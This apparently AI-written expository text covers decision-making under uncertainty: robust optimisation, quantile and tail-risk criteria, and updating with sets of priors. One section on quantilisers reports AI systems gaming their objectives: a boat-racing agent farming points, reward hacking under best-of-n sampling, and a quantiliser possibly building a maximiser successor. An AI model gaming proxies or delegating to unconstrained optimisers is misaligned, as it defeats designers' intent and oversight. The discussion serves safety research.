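Here Z is the vector of unknown quantities and E_P is the expected value under P. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's minimum rule, stated in terms of losses. Robust optimisation is the case in which 𝒫 contains every distribution on U. Operations researchers have mainly contributed ways to build sets of distributions from data and to calculate the worst case.

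Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how many papers a newsvendor should order. The seller buys q papers in the morning, before she knows the demand D, and can't return any. Suppose she pays 4 for each paper and sells it for 10. She knows demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, but not the shape of its distribution. Her set therefore contains every distribution with that mean and standard deviation. This is called a moment set, because statisticians call quantities such as the mean and variance moments.

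She sells min(q, D) papers, which is the same as (q + D − |q − D|)/2. The average of |q − D| can't exceed the square root of the average of (q − D)², and that average is 30² + (q − 100)². Her expected profit is therefore at least

5[q + 100 − √(900 + (q − 100)²)] − 4q

For a price p, a cost c, a mean m and a standard deviation σ, the order that makes this floor as high as possible is

q = m + (σ/2)[√((p − c)/c) − √(c/(p − c))]

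With these numbers it is 100 + 15(1.225 − 0.816), or about 106, and the seller's average profit is at least about 453.

The floor is the exact worst case, because one distribution in the set, the seller's least-favourable prior, reaches it. In that distribution, demand is about 75.5 with probability 0.6 and 136.7 with probability 0.4, and every order between those two values is equally profitable.

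This cautious seller orders more than the mean because running out loses a profit of 6 per missed sale, while an unsold paper loses only 4. If each paper cost her 6, she would order about 94. If demand is in fact normally distributed, the best order is about 107.6, and ordering 106 instead reduces expected profit by less than 0.2, so not knowing the distribution's shape costs her almost nothing. But if the standard deviation were above about 122, she would order nothing, because the set would then include distributions under which demand is so often zero that any order loses money on average.

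Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same moments, so a moment set always includes some that a seller with years of sales records could safely rule out. One example is a distribution with only two possible levels of demand, which few newsvendors face.

### Sets around the data

Researchers have therefore turned to sets of all distributions within a given distance, called the radius, of a reference distribution Q. Q is usually the empirical distribution, which gives each recorded observation the same weight. The sets differ in how they measure distance.

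A divergence set compares the probabilities that P and Q give to each outcome. The best-known measure is the relative entropy R(P‖Q) that Hansen and Sargent used as a penalty, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a radius ρ, the worst expected loss has the dual

max over R(P‖Q) ≤ ρ of E_P[loss] = min over θ > 0 of {θρ + θ ln E_Q[exp(loss/θ)]}

The derivation treats θ as a penalty on each unit of divergence. For a fixed θ, the distribution that maximises E_P[loss] − θR(P‖Q) is found by multiplying each probability in Q by exp(loss/θ) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The maximum is θ ln E_Q[exp(loss/θ)]. Adding θρ gives an upper bound on the worst case for every θ, and the lowest of these bounds equals the worst case. The planner can therefore search over one number instead of a whole distribution. Here the radius ρ determines θ, whereas Hansen and Sargent's decision maker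 chooses it directly.

The grower can use this set if she has n years of records. Suppose wet, mixed and dry summers have been equally common, so that A has averaged 7, B about 6.67 and C 6. In large samples, a radius of about 3/n gives 95 percent confidence that the set contains the true distribution. C has the best worst case when the radius is above about 0.0106, B when it is between about 0.0055 and 0.0106, and A when it is smaller. Under this rule she would sow C until she had about 280 years of records, B until she had about 545, and then A.

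That caution is partly justified, because A's lead over C is only 1, while A's payoff has a year-to-year standard deviation of nearly 8. After 30 harvests, the standard error of A's average is still about 1.4. But the set is also larger than she needs if she wants 95 percent confidence only in the floor for one particular crop. A radius of about 1.35/n is then enough, and B overtakes C after about 130 years.

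If the records contain no dry summer, Q gives dry summers a probability of zero, and so does every distribution at a finite relative entropy from Q. This is a serious gap in a divergence set around the records, because the grower would ignore dry summers however large she made the radius.

A Wasserstein set can include distributions that give probability to outcomes that have never occurred. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. Suppose the newsvendor's records contain ten days, each with a probability of 0.1. Changing one day's demand from 90 to 70 moves a probability of 0.1 by 20, so the new distribution is at a distance of 2 from the original.

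Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, state a general dual for sets of this kind. With a single radius ε and the distance as the cost of moving probability, it reads

worst expected loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of {λε + E_Q[max over z of (loss(z) − λ|z − Z|)]}

where Z is a recorded value and z a value to which probability might move. Let L be the loss function's Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the loss can change as the outcome changes. If λ equals L, moving probability never adds more to the loss than it costs, so the inner maximum is just the recorded loss. The worst case is therefore at most

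average loss + Lε

The two are equal if the loss keeps rising at the rate L over unlimited distances and nothing restricts the possible outcomes. Any λ below L would then make the inner maximum infinite. A convex loss, meaning one that never curves downwards, meets this condition on an unrestricted range. If outcomes are bounded, or the loss is steep only over a short stretch, the true worst case may be lower than the formula gives.

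For the newsvendor, L is 10, because each lost sale costs her 10. The formula is still exact even though demand can't fall below zero, provided the radius is small and the records include enough sales that could have been lost. The penalty is then 10ε for every order worth considering, so it lowers her guaranteed profit without changing her order. She buys the number of papers that would have been enough on 60 percent of the recorded days, as she would if she treated the records as the true distribution of demand.

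The penalty does affect choices when L depends on the decision. Suppose a forecaster predicts demand as a weighted sum of recorded inputs such as temperature, and measures loss by absolute error. If only the inputs can shift, L is the size of the vector of weights, because larger weights make the error more sensitive to the inputs. The worst case is then the average error plus ε times that size. Statisticians already used penalties of this form, which they call regularisation, to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its data. Kuhn and colleagues regard the connection as a theoretical explanation of why such penalties work well in practice.

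### Choosing the size of the set

A planner who picks the option that scores best on her data, without allowing for error, will tend to be disappointed, because the highest of many noisy scores is probably an overestimate. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Using a set of distributions offsets it, but only if the set is about the right size.

When the set is centred on an empirical distribution, the planner can choose its radius according to the amount of data. As observations accumulate, the empirical distribution approaches the true one, so she can reduce the radius towards zero. In the limit she minimises expected loss under the true distribution. A moment set has no radius to reduce, and even if the newsvendor knows the mean and standard deviation exactly, the worst case is still the two-point distribution.

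The radius can shrink very slowly when there are many unknown quantities. In d dimensions, for d of at least 3, the Wasserstein distance between a sample of n observations and a smooth true distribution typically falls in proportion to n^(−1/d). With ten unknown quantities, halving that distance takes about 1,000 times as much data. A planner who insists that her set contain the true distribution will therefore often need a very large set. She can use a much smaller one if she needs a reliable result for only one objective, as the grower did. Many planners test several radii on data they have held back. This works well if the future resembles those data, but it does not guarantee protection against surprises.

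If the truth lies outside the set, the guaranteed minimum no longer holds. Suppose the newsvendor's mean demand has fallen to 60 and she still orders 106 papers. She can't sell more than 60 on average, so her expected profit is at most about 175, far below the guaranteed 453. Considering a wider range of distributions with the old mean would not have helped. With a standard deviation of 60 instead of 30, she would have ordered about 112 papers and earned slightly less.

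The harm from errors outside the uncertainty set depends on the problem. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed their robust antennas for errors of up to 0.1 percent, then tested them with errors twenty times as large. Unwanted sensitivity in the ellipsoidal design rose only from about 0.065 to at most 0.071, and the design exceeded its limits in the intended directions by at most 0.009. The antennas did well because their set included the right kind of error and was wrong only about its size, whereas the newsvendor's set left out the change that happened.

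### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to exclude implausible distributions without losing the true one. Papagoudis and Boskos observe that an ordinary Wasserstein set has one total allowance for moving probability. In the worst case, all of it may go into the region where it does most harm, although sampling errors in a large sample tend to be spread over all regions. Their method divides the range of outcomes into regions and gives each its own allowance. With ten equal allowances, no more than a tenth of the total can come from any one region.

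In their simulations this can lead to better decisions than an ordinary Wasserstein set. For a fair comparison, they adjusted both kinds of set to contain the true distribution equally often over a given class of distributions. They have not yet derived the radius that a given sample size requires, so a user must trust that the class in the simulation resembles her own problem.

Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider a planner with several imperfect data sources, such as a small hospital that has few records of its own and many from a large medical centre whose patients are different. They build a set of distributions around each source and keep only the distributions that belong to every set. They then apply the usual worst-case rule to this smaller credal set.

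The worst case is hard to calculate because exact methods for Wasserstein sets have to cover every combination of one observation from each source. Five sources with 100 observations each give ten billion combinations. For one common type of Wasserstein set, even checking whether the sets share any distribution is intractable in general. Şen and colleagues use an approximation that grows only with the total number of observations, 500 in this example, and never understates the worst case. It was close to the exact answer wherever they could compute both. In one classification task, models trained with it fell short of the best achievable result by roughly half as much as models trained on a single source's set.

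When sources are combined in this way, one badly misjudged source can exclude the true distribution even if the others are accurate. If each of five sets has a 95 percent chance of containing the true distribution, the chance that all five do could be as low as 75 percent. Şen and colleagues also describe methods that average the sources or enclose them in one larger set. They prove that their approximation is less cautious than two common methods of this kind, which is an advantage only when the individual sets contain the true distribution. Keehan and colleagues (2025) use a single source but give older observations less weight, which would help a newsvendor whose demand is gradually falling.

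### Info-gap theory

All these methods require the planner to choose a set before she knows what it guarantees. Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, reverses the order. The planner starts with a best estimate and a result that would be good enough, then asks how wrong the estimate could be before each option falls short of that result. She picks the option that tolerates the largest error. Engineers have applied the theory to cracked beams and earthquake loads, and biologists to the protection of endangered species.

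Suppose the grower's best estimate of the chance of a wet summer is 0.40, and that mixed and dry summers split the remaining probability equally. If she needs an expected payoff of 6.5, crop A meets this requirement if the true chance is at least 0.303, so it tolerates an error of 0.097. B tolerates an error of only 0.084, and C can never reach 6.5, so she sows A. If she needs only 6, C provides it whatever the chance, so she sows C. B is the best choice only for requirements between 6 and about 6.21. With this theory she does not have to choose the width of a set, but the payoff she requires now influences her decision just as much.

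The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has called info-gap a "voodoo decision theory". He objects mainly that it examines only the neighbourhood of an estimate, although its supporters recommend it for severe uncertainty, when the estimate is likely to be badly wrong. If the true chance of a wet summer is 0.05, it does not help the grower that A tolerates slightly larger errors around 0.40 than B does. He also showed that the method is a form of maximin.

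Ben-Haim replies that info-gap is not a worst-case analysis, because it looks for an adequate result, not the best guaranteed one, and because under severe uncertainty there may be no worst case to find. Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, because for each size of error the method compares an option's worst result with the requirement, as a robust optimiser would. But the method can be useful to someone who knows what result she needs and doesn't know how wide a set to use. A grower who must earn at least 6.5 to keep the farm learns that A will earn too little if the chance of a wet summer is about ten percentage points below her estimate, and can then consider whether her estimate could be that far off.

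## Quantile and tail criteria

A grower who must earn a certain amount to keep the farm may care more about how often she falls short than about her average harvest. Some criteria suit her because they depend only on one point in the range of possible payoffs, or only on the bad end of it. Except in two limiting cases, these criteria need probabilities for the states, so someone with no prior can't use them. The simplest of them requires only a ranking of payoffs, whereas expected utility requires a scale on which their sizes are meaningful.

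### Choosing by a quantile

An option's τ-quantile, for τ between 0 and 1, is the smallest payoff z for which the chance of getting z or less is at least τ. The median is the 0.5 quantile. A quantile maximiser fixes τ and chooses the option with the highest τ-quantile. If the three summers are equally likely, the crops compare as follows.

| | Crop A | Crop B | Crop C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
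| Average | 7 | 6.67 | 6 | A |
| Median | 3 | 5 | 6 | C |
| 0.9 quantile | 18 | 13 | 6 | A |

Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, proposed this rule while looking for sensible criteria that use only the order of the payoffs. Taking the square root of every payoff in the crop table changes the averages to about 1.99 for A, 2.42 for B and 2.45 for C, which reverses their ranking. The medians become √3, √5 and √6, in the same order as before. Any transformation m that preserves order leaves the quantile ranking unchanged, because a payoff is at most z exactly when its transformed value is at most m(z), so a quantile of z becomes m(z).

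The rule can thus rank options whose results have an order but no meaningful distances between them, such as exam grades. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) points out that the rule also gives an answer where averages don't exist. A lottery that pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on has an infinite average payoff, but its median is 2.

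The grower still needs probabilities, though rough ones may be enough. If she chooses by median payoff, she sows A when a wet summer is more likely than not, and C otherwise. When her credal set ran from 0.20 to 0.50, comparing expected payoffs left all three crops unranked, but C has the highest median under every prior in that set.

At τ = 0 the quantile is the worst possible payoff, and the rule is maximin. A higher τ makes the decision maker more optimistic, and at τ = 1 she looks only at the best payoffs. In these two limiting cases she needs only a list of the possible states.

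Harsanyi's New Yorker would refuse to fly to a good job in Chicago if he followed maximin, because the plane might crash. If he chose by the median outcome, he would fly whenever the chance of a crash was below one half, even at 49 percent, and refuse whenever it was above. The median is therefore hardly an improvement on maximin when the probability is near one half.

Quantiles also produce too many ties. If crop A's payoff in a wet summer rose from 18 to 18 million, its median would still be 3, so someone choosing by the median would be indifferent between the original crop and the improved one. Manski suggested breaking such ties by comparing further quantiles in a fixed order, so that a clearly better option ranks higher.

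### Axioms for quantiles

Manski studied the rule's consequences and did not try to derive it from axioms. Christopher Chambers later showed that quantiles are essentially the only criteria that depend only on the order of payoffs and never prefer a dominated distribution. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, then gave the rule an axiomatic foundation like the one Savage gave expected utility.

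Two of her five axioms are the familiar requirements that the person can rank all options consistently and is not indifferent among all of them. A third is a continuity condition, which among other things requires infinitely many states. Under the central axiom, pivotal monotonicity, every option has a pivotal event. The payoff in that event alone determines how good the option is, as long as better payoffs stay at least as good as the pivotal one and worse payoffs stay no better. For someone who goes by the median, crop A's pivotal event is a mixed summer. Lowering A's payoff in a dry summer from 0 to −50 doesn't affect how good A is, but raising its payoff in a mixed summer from 3 to 7 makes it the best crop.

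The remaining axiom concerns beliefs. Savage inferred that a person thinks one event more likely than another if she would rather bet on it. This inference fails for a median chooser. If she gives two separate events probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, she is indifferent between betting on them because either bet would probably lose. If both bets also won on a third separate event with a probability of 0.25, the chances of winning would be 0.55 and 0.45, and she would prefer the first. Rostek's axiom requires that such a change to the payoffs outside the two events never strictly reverses a preference between the bets.

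Rostek derives a unique τ from the five axioms and, when τ is strictly between 0 and 1, a unique prior. So her theorem, like Savage's, implies that the person acts as if they had a prior. Only the order of the utilities matters. When τ is 0 or 1, many beliefs fit the same choices, because those choices depend only on which states are possible.

*A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) notes that quantiles violate the law of iterated expectations. This law says that when information arrives in stages, the average of the averages at each stage is the overall average. Medians can fail the equivalent test. Suppose there are three equally likely weather forecasts. After either of the first two, a crop pays 0, 5 or 5 with equal chances, and after the third it always pays 0. The medians after the three forecasts are 5, 5 and 0, and the median of those is 5. But without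 a forecast, the crop pays 0 five times in nine, so its median is 0. Anyone who uses quantiles for a series of decisions has to choose which of these two medians to use. *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences* (de Castro, Galvao and Nunes, 2025) develops a theory for such decisions.

### Chance constraints and the scenario method

Manski also examined the reverse rule, under which a person fixes the payoff she needs and maximises her chance of exceeding it. Planners often fix the chance as well and treat the result as a constraint. The farm that had 60 units of water for its wheat and beans might require

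P(water used ≤ 60) ≥ 0.95

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced such chance constraints in the late 1950s. This one requires the 0.95 quantile of water use to be at most 60. If the crops' water needs vary independently and follow normal distributions, the constraint has the same form as one from an ellipsoidal uncertainty set, with a safety factor Ω of about 1.645. For most other distributions, calculating the probability for even one plan can be difficult, and the planner has to know the distribution first.

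The scenario method replaces the probability with sampled cases. The planner collects N independent cases, from records or a simulation, and finds the best plan that meets the constraint in all of them.

Suppose a builder sets aside a reserve equal to the highest cost among N past projects, and wants at most a 5 percent chance that the next project will cost more. Her reserve misses that target only if all N costs fell below the 0.95 quantile of the cost distribution, which happens with probability 0.95^N, or just under 1 percent for 90 projects. She can calculate this probability without knowing the shape of the distribution.

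Marco Campi and Simone Garatti extended this in 2008 to plans with d variables and convex constraints. The chance that the chosen plan breaks the constraint more than a share ε of the time is at most

Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of N. With two crops and ε = 0.05, the planner needs 130 seasons to bring this below 1 percent. The required number depends on how many variables the plan has and not on how many quantities are uncertain. That is a great advantage over a Wasserstein set that must contain the true distribution, which needs far more data when there are many unknown quantities.

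The planner still relies on a distribution, even though she doesn't have to write it down. Her cases must be drawn independently from the same distribution as next season's weather, and a newly settled valley doesn't have 130 seasons of records. If she simulates the cases instead, the guarantee applies only to the simulator's weather. A chance constraint also doesn't limit how badly the plan fails in the 5 percent of seasons in which it is allowed to fail.

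### What a quantile ignores

Banks have used the same idea to measure risk. Value at risk at the 95 percent level is the 0.95 quantile of the loss. *Eliciting reference measures of law-invariant functionals* (2025) therefore describes Rostek's theorem as characterising preferences that value at risk can represent.

Two loans of 100 go to borrowers who default independently, each with a probability of 4 percent, and a default loses the whole sum. Either loan alone has a value at risk of 0, since it loses nothing 96 percent of the time. With both loans, the chance of at least one default is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 percent, so the value at risk is 100. If the full 200 went to one borrower, the value at risk would be 0.

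A bank that tried to keep this figure low would therefore put all its money into one loan. Rostek warns that quantiles don't reward diversification and advises against using them where the spread of outcomes matters. This feature also makes chance constraints hard to work with. Lending 100 to either borrower meets the requirement of a 95 percent chance of no loss, but lending 50 to each does not. The set of acceptable plans is therefore not convex, and most of the efficient optimisation methods depend on convexity.

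Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases. For one loan, these are the 4 percent in which the borrower defaults and 1 percent in which the borrower repays, so the average is (0.04 × 100)/0.05 = 80. For the pair, they are the 0.16 percent in which both borrowers default and 4.84 percent in which only one does, so the average is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100)/0.05 = 103.2.

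| | Value at risk | Conditional value at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to one borrower | 0 | 80 |
| 100 to each of two borrowers | 100 | 103.2 |
| 200 to one borrower | 0 | 160 |

The average now favours spreading the money. The conditional value at risk of a combination is never more than the sum of the conditional values at risk of its parts, which here is 160. This measure also responds to the size of rare losses. But averaging losses again requires a meaningful scale. The bank must also estimate how bad the worst cases are, and it can use only one record in twenty to do so.

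### A tail average as a worst case

The grower can apply the same measure to payoffs by averaging the worst part of each crop's distribution. If she averages the worst two-thirds of A's payoffs under equal probabilities, she gets (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. This is also A's lower expectation over the credal set of all priors that give no summer a probability above 1/2. Write w, m and d for the probabilities of wet, mixed and dry summers. For any prior in that set,

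18w + 3m + 0d ≥ 3(w + m) = 3(1 − d) ≥ 1.5

because d is at most 1/2. The prior with w = 0 and m = d = 1/2 reaches 1.5, so that is the minimum.

The limit of 1/2 is the original probability of 1/3 divided by the share of 2/3. For a prior q and a share β, the average over the worst β of cases equals the lowest expected payoff over all priors p with

p(s) ≤ q(s)/β for every state s

The worst such prior puts as much probability as allowed on the worst state, then on the next worst, and so on. Its probabilities sum to one exactly when it has covered the worst share β of q.

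This makes conditional value at risk a special case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's minimum rule. A grower who fully trusts q but cares only about bad outcomes chooses the same way as one who suspects that any state may be up to 1/β times as likely as it is under q, so her choices can't show which of the two she is. For the bank, β is 0.05 and the true chance of default could be up to 20 × 4 percent, or 80 percent, which gives the expected loss of 80. The representation also explains why the figure for combined loans never exceeds the sum of their separate figures, because no prior in the set gives either loan a higher expected loss than that loan's own worst prior. As with a divergence set, a state with zero probability under q has zero probability under every prior in the set.

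Her choice can depend on β. At β = 1 she uses the ordinary average and sows A. She sows B only if β is between about 0.905 and 0.933, and C below that. She could also take a weighted average of several tail averages, which theorists call a spectral risk measure. *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) uses such mixtures to combine the preferences of people who care about different quantiles. Aggregating the quantiles directly can let one person's quantile determine the choice for everybody.

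Planners can calculate tail averages efficiently thanks to a formula that Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000. The average over the worst share β equals

max over t of {t − (1/β) E[max(t − payoff, 0)]}

For crop A with β = 2/3, the best t is 3. The crop falls below that only in a dry summer, by 3, so the expected shortfall is 1. Dividing this by β gives 1.5, and the result is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. A planner can treat t as one more variable and, if everything else is linear, solve an ordinary linear program.

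### Quantilisers

Limiting how far probabilities may rise above a trusted distribution can also protect against mistakes in the objective. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the example of an AI system trained to play a boat-racing game, which learned to circle endlessly and hit the same boost for points without finishing the race. The score was a proxy for what the designers wanted, and it stopped being a good one when the system optimised it far enough.

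Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser in 2015, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. It needs a base distribution γ over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. A q-quantiliser ranks the actions by expected utility according to the proxy, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a fraction q of γ's probability, and samples one of them in proportion to γ. Despite its name, it doesn't score options by a quantile. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions with nonzero probability under γ.

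Let Q(a) be the probability that it takes action a. Keeping only a fraction q and rescaling multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that an action does and the proxy leaves out, which is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a)

The quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If q is 0.01 and the base distribution's expected harm is 0.0001, the bound is 0.01.

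Suppose all of this harm comes from one action, which people take one time in a million and which does harm of 100. If this action has the highest proxy score, a maximiser takes it every time, so its expected harm is 100. The quantiliser takes it one time in 10,000, so its expected harm is exactly 0.01.

The quantiliser has the highest expected proxy utility of any method that keeps expected harm to at most 1/q times that of the base distribution γ for every possible harm function. If a method gave some action a probability above γ(a)/q, an adversary could put all the harm on that action and break the limit. Every acceptable method must therefore keep to this cap, and the highest expected score under it comes from filling the best actions first. The result is the average score of the best fraction q of γ, whereas the tail average uses the worst fraction. The quantiliser's optimality is a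 worst-case property, and a maximiser would do better if the harm in fact fell only on low-scoring actions.

Some designs that look similar have no such guarantee. *When to use quantilization*, a post by Carey, considers agents that maximise a weighted sum of the proxy and a measure of how ordinary an action is. These agents tend to settle on a single action, which might carry all of the hidden harm.

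A designer who knows that the base distribution's expected harm is at most k can choose the q that maximises the guaranteed result, which is the quantiliser's expected score minus k/q. If the scores under γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction q averages 1 − q/2, and the best q is √(2k). With k = 0.0001, the best q is about 0.014 and the guaranteed result is about 0.986, compared with 0.4999 for imitation (q = 1). If k is 0.5 or more, imitation is best.

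### What the base distribution must be like

The bound is only as good as γ. *Embedded Agency (2019)*, an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate its expected harm. It also warns that reducing q will seem to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. If the designer underestimates the base harm by a factor of 100, the correct bound is 1, not 0.01. The method also rules out actions that people never take, including good ones.

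The proof also assumes that harm is never negative. Carey considers actions that can have hidden benefits too. The average hidden effect of the base distribution may then be close to zero only because large benefits offset large harms, and the quantiliser might discard all the actions that have those benefits. If hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If a hidden loss cannot exceed some c but benefits are unlimited, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full maximisation, never from anything between them. MIRI's summary also reports that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. This is a serious restriction for a system with wide influence, whose ordinary actions may well have large effects in both directions.

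Repeated use weakens the bound further. Suppose a person takes a certain step 1 percent of the time, and taking it three times in a row causes a disaster. If the person chooses independently each time, one in a million sequences of three choices ends in disaster. But a quantiliser with q = 0.01 takes the step every time if it has the highest proxy score, so the disaster is certain. Over n separate choices, the bound grows from 1/q to (1/q)ⁿ.

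A designer can prevent this by quantilising whole sequences at once, which restores the factor of 100 but selects much less strongly at each step. The factor also stays at 1/q if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each choice. However, a designer can't always rule out in advance that individually harmless steps will be dangerous in combination.

A quantiliser might also build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI answers that γ can make such delegation very unlikely. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds a successor. The bound covers the act of delegating, but it helps only if delegation is rare under γ, and people quite often write programs that maximise things.

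### Tests of quantilisers

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel (2017)*, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, tested quantilisers in a simple grid world. Between one and four tiles gave a true reward of 0.9, and another displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. A standard learning algorithm got stuck on the false tile. The quantiliser observed similar rewards but earned much higher true rewards, although these varied more between runs. Its best setting depended on the number of good tiles, which a designer might not know.

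Carey used human demonstrations in three harder tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. In each, the system that maximised the proxy exploited it and did badly by the true measure, and the quantilisers did better. The quantiliser with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation at hopping. In the other two tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only one of the three in which they had a theoretical guarantee.

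The theory assumes that the system samples exactly from the best fraction of a known distribution, but Carey's systems learned from a limited number of recorded games. Pinball had 380, so the top 1 percent contained fewer than four. The tests therefore support quantilising over maximising a bad proxy, but they give little reason to expect quantilising to beat imitation unless good demonstrations are plentiful.

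Developers of language models often use best-of-n sampling, a close relative of the quantiliser, in which a model produces n answers and a scoring system picks one. An answer can win only if it is among the n samples, so both its probability and the expected harm are at most n times what they were under the original model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models (2025)* studies how the true quality of answers changes as this selection becomes stronger. Quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Where it rises and then falls, selecting harder beyond the turning point distorts the model's output without improving it, so a developer needs some measure of true quality to know when to stop.

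## Changing one's mind with a set of priors

The rules so far cover a grower who chooses once. Often she gets news between planning and acting, and has to revise her probabilities. With a single prior she would use Bayes' rule, which removes the states that the news excludes and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. With a set of priors, the obvious method is to apply Bayes' rule to each one, which theorists call prior-by-prior updating.

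Suppose the chance of a wet summer is between 0.20 and 0.50, mixed and dry summers split the rest equally, and a completely reliable forecast rules out a dry summer. The chance of a wet summer is now 0.2/0.6, or 1/3, under the lowest prior and 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, under the highest. The lower expectations become 8 for A, about 7.67 for B and 6 for C, so she sows A. She would have planned to do the same if she had known in advance that a forecast would tell her whether the summer would be dry, because the plan with the highest lower expectation, 7.2, is to sow C if the forecast is for a dry summer and A otherwise.

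Gilboa and Marinacci compare the priors to experts. Under prior-by-prior updating, every expert learns from the news, but the grower still listens to all of them equally, including any who thought the news very unlikely. Under the opposite method, maximum-likelihood updating, she keeps only the priors under which the news was most probable. Here she keeps only the prior with a 0.50 chance of a wet summer, and updating it raises that chance to exactly 2/3. Gilboa and Marinacci consider both methods extreme, and in 2011 they knew of no axioms for any method in between.

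### A reversal on Ellsberg's urn

Prior-by-prior updating can also make someone abandon a good plan. Suppose a bettor on Ellsberg's urn (30 red balls, 60 black or yellow) has a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, she may choose whether the ticket pays on red or on black. (Dollars here stand for utilities.)

Before the draw, planning to choose black amounts to betting on black or yellow, and planning to choose red amounts to betting on red or yellow. The lowest chances of winning are 2/3 and 1/3 respectively, so under the minimum rule she plans to choose black.

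Now someone draws the ball and tells her that it is not yellow. If the urn holds b black balls, the chance of red is 30/(30 + b), which is between 1/3 and 1. The chance of black is b/(30 + b), which is between 0 and 2/3. The lowest chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so she switches to red.

Black appealed to her because she would win on black or yellow, and fewer black balls meant more yellow ones. She loses this protection once she learns that the ball isn't yellow. But switching to red turns her ticket into a bet on red or yellow, which she valued at $33.33 before the draw, compared with $66.67 for black or yellow. If she foresees the switch and can name her colour without hearing the news, she will pay up to $33.33 not to hear it.

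A Bayesian would never pay to avoid free information. She can always ignore it, so under her own prior she can't expect to do worse by receiving it.

A bettor who doesn't foresee the switch may do something foolish. Suppose she can take a bet on red or yellow for free, or pay $1 for the ticket that lets her choose later. She pays because she intends to choose black, but if the ball isn't yellow, she switches to red. Whatever the ball's colour, she ends up $1 worse off than if she had taken the free bet.

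### Dilation

News can also make a precise probability vague. Suppose the bettor tosses a fair coin without looking at it. There is also some unrelated claim about which she knows nothing, such as Gilboa's that all Arbodytes are Cyclophines, so her priors give it every probability e from 0 to 1. A friend who knows both results tells her that they match, meaning that the coin landed heads exactly if the claim is true. By Bayes' rule, the chance of heads is now

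(1/2)e / [(1/2)e + (1/2)(1 − e)] = e

The chance of heads was one half under every prior, and now it can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the prior. Statisticians call this dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied it in 1993. Maximum-likelihood updating does not prevent it, because every prior gave a match the same probability of one half.

One can defend the result because, once the bettor knows that the two match, a bet on heads is also a bet on the unknown claim, which she was already wary of betting on. However, if the friend had said that they did not match, the chance of heads would have become 1 − e, which covers the same interval. She therefore knows in advance that either answer will take away her confidence in a coin she knows to be fair. Before the answer she would pay $40 for a ticket worth $100 on heads, and after it she would pay nothing. She would also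 give the friend up to $10 to stay quiet until she had bought the ticket.

### Elga's two bets

Sets of priors can cause problems over a series of choices even when a person learns nothing new along the way. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes two bets on a proposition H, such as rain tomorrow, for which a person's probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.8.

| | H true | H false | Lower expectation |
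|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 | −$5 |
| Bet B | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 | $5 |

She knows she will be offered A and then B, she cares only about money, and her opinion of H won't change between the two. If she judges each bet separately by the minimum rule, she declines both, although accepting both would guarantee her $5. Someone with a single prior would always accept at least one, since A is favourable when the chance of H is below 0.6 and B is favourable when it is above 0.4. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person must have precise probabilities.

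He considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. The person could bet as if her probability were 0.45, the midpoint of her range, and so accept both bets. But she would then value a ticket worth $100 on H at exactly $45, and evidence too vague to justify a probability of 0.45 can hardly justify that price. Or she could narrow her set to fit her actions, so that after declining A she keeps only probabilities of 0.6 or more. By the same rule, someone who put on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain, although she knows that her clothes are no evidence about the weather.

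A more promising reply is that she should evaluate whole plans. Accepting both bets pays $5 more than declining both, whether or not H is true, so she should rule out any plan to decline both. Elga answers with the example of Sally, who has declined A and is now considering B. Accepting or declining B has the same results for her as for someone who was never offered A. If Sally cares only about money, Elga argues, rationality can't require her to accept B while allowing the other person to decline it.

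Sally avoids the problem if she can commit in advance, for instance by telling a broker to place both bets. Otherwise she has to carry out her plan just because she made it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Elga thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. Isaac Levi, who proposed E-admissibility, thought a person may decline both bets, because she has no duty to use the same prior each time.

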